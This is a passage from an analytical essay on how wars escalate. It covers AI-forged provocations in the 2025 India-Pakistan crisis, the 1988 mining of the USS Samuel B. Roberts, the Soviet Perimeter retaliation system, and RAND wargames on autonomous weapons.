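Johnson opens his essay with this incident. The academic article behind the essay, *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), argues that a group that wants a nuclear war no longer needs a nuclear weapon, because it can mislead people who already have them. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his later book in Arms Control Today, describes this as a new dimension of catalytic war, in which outsiders exploit other countries' arsenals.

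Johnson gives three reasons why catalytic escalation has become easier. Commanders receive more information than they can check. States are automating more of the systems that warn of an attack and pass on orders, and operators may trust a computer's judgement too much. AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. He adds that people under stress judge quickly and tend to see what they expect.

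In one of his invented scenarios, someone floods social media with faked satellite images that show a country moving its mobile nuclear missiles. Its rival cannot tell in time whether the images are real, and it attacks first. In another, a state hires hackers to leak a fake video of a second state's generals planning a strike on a third. The video enters the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system, and that state attacks.

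Both stories depend on a government going to war on evidence that it has not confirmed. Nuclear powers have their own satellites, radars and informants, which would not confirm what a forged video shows. Lin-Greenberg's finding that leaders usually look for a way out of a crisis also counts against Johnson. In the 2016 case, Asif should have checked before posting his threat, but a tweet is far less serious than a missile launch. Johnson accepts that his scenarios could end differently if software exposed the forgery or the accused state privately reassured its rival.

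Johnson also imagined a milder version that came close to what happened in 2025. In it, a terrorist attack with many victims causes a crisis between two nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan, and someone then makes the crisis worse with a propaganda campaign. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online on 10 May, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They give no instance of either government acting on these fakes, and the ceasefire came the same day. But they argue that a forgery can do harm even if nobody believes it, because it may create just enough doubt to make caution look weak.

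A single crisis that ended well supports few conclusions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar point about the Cold War, when no smaller conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, and that relied on good communication and on having hours to decide. They argue that AI may worsen communication and shorten the time to decide, although better tools for verifying information could offset some of the damage.

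Johnson argues persuasively that AI makes a provocation easier to fake, but he has less evidence that leaders will start a nuclear war because of a fake. The danger is probably greatest when a forgery adds to a real attack, because the victim's leaders are already angry and have good reason to expect another attack.

### A different use of the word

In his 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, the political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in another sense, to describe the nuclear posture of a state that has a few weapons and a powerful patron, usually the United States. In a crisis, the state hints that it may reveal or use its weapons, hoping to alarm the patron into intervening on its behalf. Narang's examples include Pakistan in the late 1980s and much of the 1990s, as well as Israel and South Africa.

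A state with this posture is already a party to the dispute. It wants its patron to notice what it is doing, and often wants the patron to stop the fighting. The third party in catalytic escalation is an outsider that usually hides its role and wants the others to fight. American diplomacy in May 2025 therefore has no bearing on whether the Pahalgam attack was catalytic in Lin's sense.

### Time and means to find out who did it

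Before retaliating, a government can try to identify the attacker from clues the operation left behind, which Lin calls technical attribution. All-source attribution also draws on spies, intercepted messages and knowledge of motives, and it produces a judgement that can seldom be proved.

He lists five things that make attribution harder: the attacker uses new methods, leaves no technical clues, keeps its plans perfectly secret, has no obvious motive, or strikes when the victim must respond too fast to investigate. All five rarely occur together, so he thinks attribution is less hopeless than people often suppose. He wrote about cyberattacks, but most of the list applies to gunmen too.

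The victim has most control over the last of these. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which engineers would design nuclear command systems to slow down when they receive anomalous data. This would give people time to check a warning, though they would still need a way to do so. Forces that can survive an attack also give leaders time, as they did in the Cold War.

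The evidence also has to persuade people outside the victim's government. Pakistan's offer of a neutral inquiry might have helped, but India expected it to be a delaying tactic. A useful inquiry would need investigators whom both countries had accepted before the next attack and who had access to suspects and records on both sides of the border.

Threats meant to deter a state from using proxies can also make catalytic escalation easier. In a speech two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not distinguish between the masterminds of terrorism and governments that sponsor it. This may discourage Pakistan from using militants, but if India assumes sponsorship whenever militants attack, a small group that wants a war can start one.

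Delay also has drawbacks. If Indian intelligence was right that more attacks were coming, waiting for the investigators to finish would have left people in danger, and few governments could resist pressure from an angry public for eight months. In the meantime, a government can guard likely targets and take steps it can later reverse. In April 2025 both countries expelled diplomats and closed border crossings, which they could have reopened if the evidence had pointed to somebody else.

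## A weapon set in advance: the mine that struck the USS Samuel B. Roberts in 1988

Unlike the gunmen at Pahalgam, who chose their victims and when to shoot, the people who lay a naval contact mine choose neither. It explodes when a ship touches it, usually after they have gone. In April 1988 such a mine nearly sank an American frigate, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, and led to the US Navy's largest surface battle since the Second World War.

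### Mines in the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and from 1984 both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. Iran concentrated on ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which supported Iraq. In 1987 the United States put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy could escort them. *Gulf of Conflict* (Crist 2009) reports that American commanders assumed Iran would not risk challenging the escorts directly.

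The first convoy sailed on 22 July 1987. The Americans had published its schedule so that neither Iran nor Iraq would attack it by accident. The following night an Iranian vessel laid nine mines across the convoy's path, and on 24 July the tanker *Bridgeton* struck one. Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, the American commander in the Gulf, wrote that evening that there was "no question" the Iranians had targeted the convoy.

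That September, American helicopters caught an Iranian ship, the *Iran Ajr*, laying mines off Bahrain and attacked it. The ship had set out with 18 mines and still had ten aboard when American commandos seized it. Iran admitted the ship was carrying mines but denied laying them.

On 14 April 1988 the *Roberts* was returning from an escort mission when a lookout spotted three mines ahead. Commander Paul Rinn sent everyone he could spare above the main deck and tried to back the ship out along its own wake, but it hit another mine. The explosion broke the ship's keel, let in more than 2,000 tons of water and started fires that burned for about four hours. Ten sailors needed evacuation, but nobody died.

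*No Higher Honor* (Cox, 2018), an official US Navy history, says that an Iranian navy cargo ship, the *Charak*, had laid 12 mines ahead of the frigate's track the night before. Cox warns that sources on these operations often conflict. The International Court of Justice describes the physical evidence in *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), its judgment in a suit that Iran later brought. Belgian, Dutch and American crews searched the area and found moored mines whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including some from the *Iran Ajr*.

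Four days after the explosion, the United States launched Operation Praying Mantis. American ships warned the Iranians on two oil platforms to leave and then opened fire. When Iranian forces came out to fight, the Americans sank the frigate *Sahand*, the missile boat *Joshan* and several speedboats, and crippled a second frigate, the *Sabalan*. At least 45 men died on the *Sahand* and, by Cox's count, 15 on the *Joshan*. Two American marines died when their helicopter crashed, apparently without having been hit.

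Washington wanted to hurt Iran enough to stop the minelaying, but it also tried to limit the battle. It called off an attack on a third platform and let the Iranians tow the *Sabalan* home. But Iraq happened to open a major land offensive the same day, which gave Iran another reason to think the United States had joined the war on Iraq's side. If Iranian leaders thought so, the deliberate reprisal had also crossed a line Washington did not mean to cross.

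### Laying the mine and setting it off

The decision to lay a mine comes well before the mine explodes. The gap was less than a day for the *Roberts*, but it can be years. The three questions that separate the escalation mechanisms have different answers at the time of the decision and at the time of the explosion.

| Question | When the mines were laid | When the mine exploded |
|---|---|---|
| Did the responsible leaders intend the act? | Somebody ordered the minefield, though perhaps not Iran's leaders | Nobody chose this ship or this moment |
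| Did they recognise that it could cross a threshold? | Very probably | Nobody was there to judge |
| Did an outside party set it off? | Only if Iraq laid the mine | No, the frigate touched it while trying to escape |

From the minelayer's point of view, the mine worked as it should when it exploded under a ship. The escalation looks accidental if judged only by the moment of the explosion, because no leader intended that event. But a farmer who digs a pit to catch trespassers cannot call it an accident when one falls in while the farmer is asleep.

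The decision to lay the mines doesn't fully explain the escalation either. If the lookout had seen the field a few minutes earlier, Rinn might have stopped outside it, and there would probably have been no Praying Mantis, even though the Iranians had made the same decision. The Americans already considered minelaying serious enough to attack the *Iran Ajr* for it, but damage to a warship was more serious, and that depended on the explosion.

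Intention is best judged at the time the mine is laid, by the kind of result it was meant to produce. Whether that result comes about depends on the explosion. An act can be deliberate even if no particular victim was chosen. In January 1917, Germany's leaders did not know which American ships their U-boats would sink, although, unlike with a mine, a captain would still decide each attack.

This also makes the mine easier to classify than Schelling's roulette box, whose owner hopes it will never start a war. A minelayer may be content if the mines only keep ships away, but usually accepts that they will sink some.

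### Deliberate, inadvertent or accidental

The escalation was deliberate if the leaders who authorised the minefield accepted that an American warship might hit a mine, even if they did not want that to happen. The field lay in the central Gulf's main eastbound shipping channel, according to *Mine Strike!*, a web page about the explosion. The United States said it had warned Iran four times that it would not accept minelaying in international or neutral waters. The Iranians had also seen from the *Bridgeton* that a mine on a convoy route could hit a ship under American escort.

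Cox says it is unknown whether the Iranians targeted the *Roberts* itself. They had a motive, because the frigate had repeatedly got in the way of the *Sabalan*, which was notorious for firing into the crew quarters of merchant ships. Iran was also fairly good at tracking American ships. But it laid another minefield about 60 miles away that same night, which suggests a wider campaign more than an ambush of one ship.

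The mining would count as inadvertent escalation if Iran's leaders thought Washington would attach little importance to a mined warship. They had some reason to expect a mild response. The United States had responded to the *Bridgeton* mining by sending minesweepers and helicopters. That October, after a missile hit another reflagged tanker, the *Sea Isle City*, American destroyers gave the men on a disused oil platform 20 minutes to leave before shelling it.

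However, a government that expects even a mild reprisal knows that it is crossing a line, as Germany's did in 1917. In 1987 the CIA thought Iran might even welcome one kind of strong reaction. *Fighting Iran* (Mobley, 2016) describes the agency's reasoning that a successful attack on an escorted ship would start an argument in the United States about being in the Gulf at all, and that Tehran would probably expect that argument to weaken American resolve. An attack made for that reason would be deliberate, however badly it turned out.

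The escalation could have been accidental in several ways. One is that a moored mine can break its cable and drift into waters nobody intended to mine. That is unlikely here, since the searchers found moored mines in the same area and Cox describes the one that exploded as moored.

The mines might instead have been meant for other shipping, such as tankers trading with Kuwait. The frigate would then have been the wrong target, much like London on 24 August 1940. But a bomber crew can believe it has found the right place, whereas anyone who lays contact mines in a busy channel knows they will explode under any ship that hits them. The escalation would be accidental only if the minelayers had good reason to believe that American ships would stay away.

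The most serious possibility is that Iran's leaders had not approved the minefield. The Revolutionary Guards had a naval arm separate from Iran's regular navy, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how well Tehran controlled it. A June 1987 estimate found little evidence that the Guards were acting as a "rogue elephant" in the Gulf, according to Mobley, but some analysts thought a local commander might attack an American ship without orders.

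According to one account, on the website Weapons and Warfare, the Guards laid the mines and the regular navy went out almost at once to sweep them. If the Guards acted against their government's wishes, the escalation was accidental in RAND's sense, because the act was unauthorised. Cox's version suggests otherwise, because the *Charak* belonged to the regular navy. The ship's ownership does not settle the question, though, since the Guards had more or less commandeered a navy ship for the *Iran Ajr* mission.

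Iran's explanation would make the case catalytic. Iran suggested that Iraq might have laid the mine, and said that Iraq wanted to draw other countries into the war. Iraq did have that interest, and it had laid mines of its own. But the serial numbers are strong evidence against this theory, unless Iraq had obtained Iranian mines.

On the public evidence, "deliberate" is the best label. Iranian records could change that. The order for the minefield would show who approved it, and the *Charak*'s charts would show whether the mine had moved. Tracking reports from 13 April would show whether the crew knew an American frigate was due. Records of any discussion in Tehran would show what reaction the leaders expected. Iran has denied laying the mine, so it has little reason to open such files.

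### The Oil Platforms case

Iran sued the United States in 1992 over the platforms that American forces had destroyed in October 1987 and April 1988. The United States replied that it had acted in self-defence. To establish this defence, it had to prove that Iran was responsible for an "armed attack" on it, which in international law means only the gravest uses of force.

The International Court of Justice held that the United States had not proved that Iran laid the mine that hit the *Roberts*. Iran and Iraq had both been laying mines during their war, so evidence that Iran had laid others was not enough. The judges called the matching serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They did not find Iraq responsible, and did not need to, because the burden of proof was on the United States.

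The judges also considered whether Iran had aimed at the United States in the 1987 incidents. They found no evidence that the *Iran Ajr*'s alleged minelaying was aimed specifically at the United States. They also found it unproven that Iran had laid the mine that struck the *Bridgeton* to harm that ship or other American vessels. Bernsen had been certain within hours that it had, but a commander who has to protect the next convoy can act on weaker evidence than a court can.

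The judges reasoned in much the same way about the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. If Iran had fired it from more than 100 kilometres away, as the Americans said, Iran could not have aimed it at that particular ship and could only have programmed it to hit something in Kuwaiti waters.

This test is stricter than the one for deliberate escalation. A government that mines a channel knowing that American warships use it has escalated deliberately, even if it did not have the United States particularly in mind. Relying on specific aim is open to objection when the weapon is a mine, because the less a weapon discriminates between ships, the more easily its owner can say it was not meant for the one it hit.

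The court did "not exclude the possibility" that the mining of one warship might be an armed attack and enough to justify self-defence, but in this case the evidence against Iran was inconclusive.

It also found that attacking the platforms was neither necessary nor proportionate. The United States had complained to Iran many times about minelaying, but there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. Praying Mantis as a whole was a disproportionate response to damage to a single ship that had not sunk or lost any crew. Iran still lost its claim, because the treaty it relied on protected only commerce between the two countries, and the attacks had not interrupted any.

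### The duties of whoever lays a mine

No operator is present when a contact mine goes off, so an international convention of 1907 put the duties on whoever lays it. Under the State Department's official American text, a country at war that uses anchored mines must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If it stops watching over them, it must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger is as soon as military needs allow.

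The convention also requires an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and an unanchored one within an hour of leaving its layer's control. Following these rules makes an accident much less likely, and a minelayer who ignores them can foresee that a stray mine might hit the wrong ship.

The convention also forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping. Like the typology, this rule depends on what people intended when they laid the mines. A government can easily evade it by naming some military purpose as well.

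Whether a government announces a minefield is useful evidence of what it wants. An announced minefield works mainly as a barrier, since ships can go around it. A secret one in a shipping channel can work only by hitting ships or by frightening crews after the first explosion. Iran denied laying the minefield that damaged the *Roberts*, so it is unlikely to have warned anyone about it.

Iran, then called Persia, and the United States both signed the convention. But a legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, and that it does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The study finds that the convention has nevertheless shaped customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken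 customary law by giving no notice of mines in Nicaragua's harbours, according to Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*.

That article is about the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf, which Iran mined again in 2026. Iranian crews reportedly laid mines from small boats in the dark without recording where, and some of the mines drifted. By April Iran apparently could not find them all.

Lost mines raise a problem that did not arise with the *Roberts*, because the people who laid them may change their minds before a ship is hit. Suppose Iran's leaders want ships hit in March, but agree to a ceasefire in April and sincerely want to keep it. If a lost mine then sinks a tanker, the sinking is better classified as accidental than deliberate, although the leaders are still to blame for having kept no charts.

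Iran's more recent conduct does not suggest such a change of mind. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that American forces destroyed an unmanned Iranian vessel on 29 November 2026 as it was trying to lay mines in the strait. The Guards' navy said that two oil tankers caught fire there two days later after striking mines. According to MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Sea Mines in Hormuz, Iran Says* (2026), the Guards accused the ships of breaking Iranian rules and threatened serious consequences for any others that used unauthorised routes.

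## Retaliation arranged in advance: the Soviet Perimeter system

A government that arranges its nuclear retaliation in advance can specify the conditions for it more exactly than people who lay a mine, which explodes under whatever ship comes along.

Herman Kahn took this idea to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a doomsday machine, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer linked to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Nobody could stop it, so an enemy could not hope that the Americans would lose their nerve. Kahn thought the machine would be a frightening, convincing and fairly cheap deterrent, but he rejected it because any deterrent may fail, and if this one failed it would kill too many people too automatically.

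In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. It would let surviving Soviet missiles strike back even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders.

### How Perimeter worked

The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe parts of the procedure. Together they give roughly this sequence:

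1. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the national leaders send a "preliminary command". This opens the channels for a launch order and allows a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions.
2. Sensors look for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether the leaders can still communicate. If they can, the decision stays with them.
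4. If contact is lost, authority to launch passes to a crew in a protected bunker.
5. Once someone gives the order, command rockets take off and transmit it directly to missiles in their silos, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The preliminary command did not order a launch, so Soviet leaders could send it when they only suspected an attack and then wait. Podvig sees this as an advantage of the Soviet approach, because leaders could put off deciding whether to retaliate until they were sure of an attack.

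On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart without recognising that this was a test of the system. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff, the high command of the Soviet armed forces, had sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station transmitted a launch order to a rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched.

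### What the crew decided

Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman gives the crew a larger role. According to The Independent's review of his book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet leaders considered a version in which computers would order the retaliation, but dropped it. Perimeter, introduced in 1985, depended instead on fairly junior duty officers in underground bunkers.

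An officer could in principle refuse to launch, but he would be sitting in a bunker with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. When Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, what he would have done, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Former Soviet officials interviewed for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) also disagreed about how automatic the system was. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer in the missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, said that leaders in extreme danger could release a block, after which sensors would launch the rockets. He was sure that the rockets were operational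 by the early 1980s.

But General Andriian Danilevich, a leading strategist on the General Staff, said the General Staff had rejected automatic launch because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the sensors, told Hines that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov is right, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic version that he told Hines existed.

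A 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, supports Danilevich and Surikov. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes his complaint that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Belyakov was well placed to know whether such a system existed, and is unlikely to have complained if it did. Podvig concludes that the Soviet command system never operated in a fully automatic mode, but he says that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew had. Most probably, Perimeter automated the sending of the order, but a person still had to give it.

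There is little information about Perimeter's present state. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was modernising the system and keeping it on alert. In 2009 ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that it was still in place but on lower alert. Podvig thinks Russia probably still follows the basic Soviet procedures. However, since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any have exploded.

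### A decision with a condition attached

If a duty officer launches after a real attack, the escalation is deliberate, because the leaders gave him the authority and he used it as they intended. According to Blair, American commanders had similar powers from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

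The fully automatic version is harder to classify, because the Soviet leaders might all have been dead by the time the missiles flew. If they had built it and switched it on during a crisis, they would have made a conditional decision to launch if nuclear weapons hit the country and nobody could reach the leaders. As with the mine, the classification depends on what people intended when they set the system, just as a will carries out the wishes of the person who signed it after that person has died. The leaders would have intended a launch in just these circumstances and known what it would do, so the launch would be deliberate escalation, turning a one-sided nuclear attack into an exchange.

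If there were no attack, but faulty sensors and a broken cable produced the same signals, the computer would apply the same rule and launch the same rockets. This launch would be accidental, because the leaders never decided to fire nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked them. An engineer who examined only the computer could not tell the two cases apart. The classification depends on whether the rule's condition was really met, however well the computer worked.

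If an outsider had planted the false signals, the launch would also be catalytic. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could try to use an automated nuclear system to start a war between their enemies.

Leaders who switch on such a system know it might go wrong. As in Schelling's brinkmanship, they choose that risk deliberately, but a mistaken launch is still accidental.

Soviet designers took that risk seriously. When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was switched on only in a crisis. Requiring several signs of attack also reduces the risk. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected several American missiles, but this would not have met Perimeter's conditions because nothing had exploded.

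Requiring several signs of an attack protects against error only if the signs have separate causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false seismic reading, a false radiation reading and a loss of contact with Moscow each have a one in a thousand chance of happening during a crisis. If the three are unrelated, the chance of all three is one in a billion. If the usual cause of both the seismic reading and the lost contact is an earthquake, the chance is closer to one in a million.

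### When the rule works but the situation is wrong

A rule can also work exactly as written in a situation its designers never considered. If the United States launched one missile by mistake and it destroyed the Kremlin and the General Staff's command post, the sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion, and contact with the leaders really would be lost.

An automatic system would launch without discussion, whereas living leaders might have held back. Podvig reports, from an interview with a former Soviet official, that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it an accident. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union publicly threatened a full response to even one nuclear weapon, but that its leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do.

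The written condition was met, which suggests that the launch was deliberate. But the leaders wanted to retaliate against an attack, and their sensors could detect only explosions and lost communications, so the written condition only approximated what they intended. If none of them had considered a stray missile, the launch would be accidental even though nothing in their system had failed, because they never intended to start a nuclear war over someone else's mistake.

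The launch would instead be deliberate if an adviser had pointed out the problem and the leaders had kept the rule anyway, perhaps because an enemy could more easily defeat a more careful rule. They would then have accepted a launch in this situation too. The people who mined the Persian Gulf were in a similar position if they knew that American warships used the channel.

The term "inadvertent escalation" does not suit a nuclear launch, even one made under a rule with unforeseen results, because everyone knows that a launch crosses a threshold. It can suit a smaller step. Suppose a government programs an air-defence battery to shoot down any aircraft that enters a certain zone, and regards this as routine. The battery shoots down a plane that the enemy relies on for warning of nuclear attack. The escalation is inadvertent because the government meant to shoot down every intruder but did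 not realize how much this one mattered to the enemy.

### Threats that rely on a machine

Kahn's machine was supposed to deter the enemy from starting a war, which it could do only if the enemy knew about it. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich thought was "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Belyakov's paper had proposed telling the adversary about the automatic system.

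Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an open threat of this kind would work. They reasoned that a leader who threatens nuclear war may back down when the time comes, whereas a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to. Handing the launch decision to a computer makes it harder to back down, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken.

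British respondents read two versions of a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first, President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, which they read afterward, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. Half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and the others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically on a signal from Russia's early-warning systems. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangements.

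The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. When either kind of explicit nuclear threat was made, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who read both nuclear threats in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from those to the explicit threat that left Putin in control.

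| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing Russia's line | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower; 20 per cent strongly opposed it, against 11 per cent | About 13 percentage points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
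| 117 MPs | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39 per cent under either threat, yet they were slightly less willing to defy the automated one, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would then be easier to justify to voters.

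These results give limited support to the idea that automation makes a threat more effective. The scenario was hypothetical, and all the respondents were British. They also knew for certain that the system was on, which a real government would find hard to prove to an enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, and worry that some leaders may be tempted to.

The public had good reason to fear an accident. The system in the experiment would fire when early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, without waiting for an explosion, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could set it off if it appeared to show either one.

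### Two rules that trigger each other

A retaliation rule that is safe on its own may become dangerous when it interacts with another side's rule. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine rival countries whose borders are guarded by millions of AI-controlled drones. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program "red lines" into the drones, which attack at once if the other side crosses one. The responses are too aggressive, so each crosses another red line and triggers a further attack. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult in practice, and their own people see stopping as weakness. The result is a world war that kills almost everyone.

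A smaller example shows the mechanism. Blue's drones have orders to destroy any Red drone that crosses the border, along with the group it came from. Red's drones have orders to destroy the nearest Blue control station if Red loses a group. If a control station is attacked, Blue's rule is to bomb Red's airfields. One night, a gust blows a Red drone across the border. Every sensor reading is correct, both fleets follow their orders, and Blue ends up bombing Red's airfields.

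The drone's crossing was an accident. Each reply was deliberate, because a government had chosen in advance to respond that way to that kind of event, knowing the response would be serious. But neither government had decided to go to war over a drone blown across by the wind. If neither had considered how the two sets of rules would interact, the escalation to war was inadvertent, as in Posen's scenario. If both had seen the danger and kept their rules to frighten each other, they were practising brinkmanship.

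Critch and Tsimerman classify their scenario as "intentional" killing because the states meant their drones to kill somebody. They compare this to the legal principle that a person who sets out to murder one victim is also guilty of murdering bystanders. That principle concerns guilt for the deaths, but the type of escalation depends on whether the leaders foresaw the thresholds their rules would cross.

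Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on how large each reply is compared with the attack it answers. If every reply does 1.5 times as much damage, the tenth does nearly 58 times as much as the original incident. If every reply does 0.8 times as much, the tenth does about 11% of the original damage.

When the two sides have different rules, the product of their multipliers determines whether the damage grows. If Red uses 0.8 and Blue uses 1.5, the product is 1.2, so the damage grows by a fifth with each full round, even though Red always does less than it suffered. Red could stop the growth by cutting its own multiplier below two thirds, but it would have to know Blue's rule to work that out, and Blue may well want to keep its rule secret.

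## Autonomous weapons in a RAND wargame

Red's and Blue's drones follow fixed rules, but a person still has to decide when to switch such weapons on and how much to leave to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), Yuna Wong, John Yurchak and seven colleagues explored these human decisions in a wargame, an exercise in which people play the leaders in an invented conflict. They reported that the speed of the players' autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It is not obvious that this escalation fits RAND's 2008 definition of inadvertent, because the players chose the systems' settings but not the individual attacks.

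### A crisis at machine speed

Wong described the game in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if both sides made decisions at machine speed.

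Military writers usually distinguish three levels of autonomy: a person must approve each shot, the weapon fires unless a person stops it, or it fires with nobody supervising. The players in the wargame set their systems to different levels of autonomy during the conflict to show resolve and commitment.

In a slower conflict, a government can take a step, see that it has alarmed the other side more than it expected, and stop. Machines can take many steps before anyone in authority has understood the reaction to the first. If two fleets of drones exchange fire every two minutes, and leaders need an hour to find out and intervene, there will be 30 more exchanges in that time. If each is 10 per cent heavier than the last, the fighting will be about 17 times as intense as when it began.

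Before the game, the researchers speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or even noticing. But the fighting grew until it killed people. Wong said this "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards. She also said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

Burgess Laird, a co-author of the report, thinks speed could also lead to escalation before any machine has fired. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), he argues that a state facing autonomous weapons may strike first because it fears it would otherwise have to fight from a much weaker position. Such a strike would be deliberate escalation, even though fear of a machine prompted it.

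### One game and its successors

RAND calls its report exploratory. A single game can show that a course of events is possible and reveal problems that nobody had considered. Wong recalls Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list what has not occurred to them.

One game cannot show how likely the escalation was, because an outcome that would happen in only one crisis in ten could still occur in a single game. One game also cannot isolate the cause. To find out how much speed mattered, researchers would have to run the same crisis again with slower weapons. The organisers also have to decide how imaginary weapons behave, so their assumptions affect the result.

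Escalation of this kind may not need machines. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, cites a 2022 wargame about Taiwan by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The wargame found that unintended escalation could quickly get out of control as the two sides crossed red lines without a shared idea of where those lines were.

Some later games have tried to isolate the effects of AI. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience and were randomly assigned different amounts of information about how far a rival great power relied on AI. Researchers can therefore attribute differences in the players' decisions to that information.

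Breaking Defense (2024) reported on another game, held by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. It was set six years ahead in the South China Sea, where an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines against China. Both superpowers had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft, some under remote control and others run by AI. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for such craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. The game did not measure how much the rules would help. But the players' conclusion fits the arithmetic of two retaliation rules that trigger each other, since one side can sometimes stop the retaliation from growing by making its own replies milder.

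### Autonomy as a signal

A player who gives up control to show resolve is using a version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies the idea to weapons that a state openly switches to autonomous operation.

Sacks imagines crewed enemy ships approaching a naval blockade where autonomous weapons will attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the attacker has understood the threat. The table lists Sacks's four combinations and, in the last column, the escalation mechanism that RAND's definitions suggest if a clash follows.

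| Situation | Are the weapons predictable? | Does the attacker understand the threat? | How a clash would probably begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire deterrence | Yes | Yes | Deliberately, because the attacker crosses a known line |
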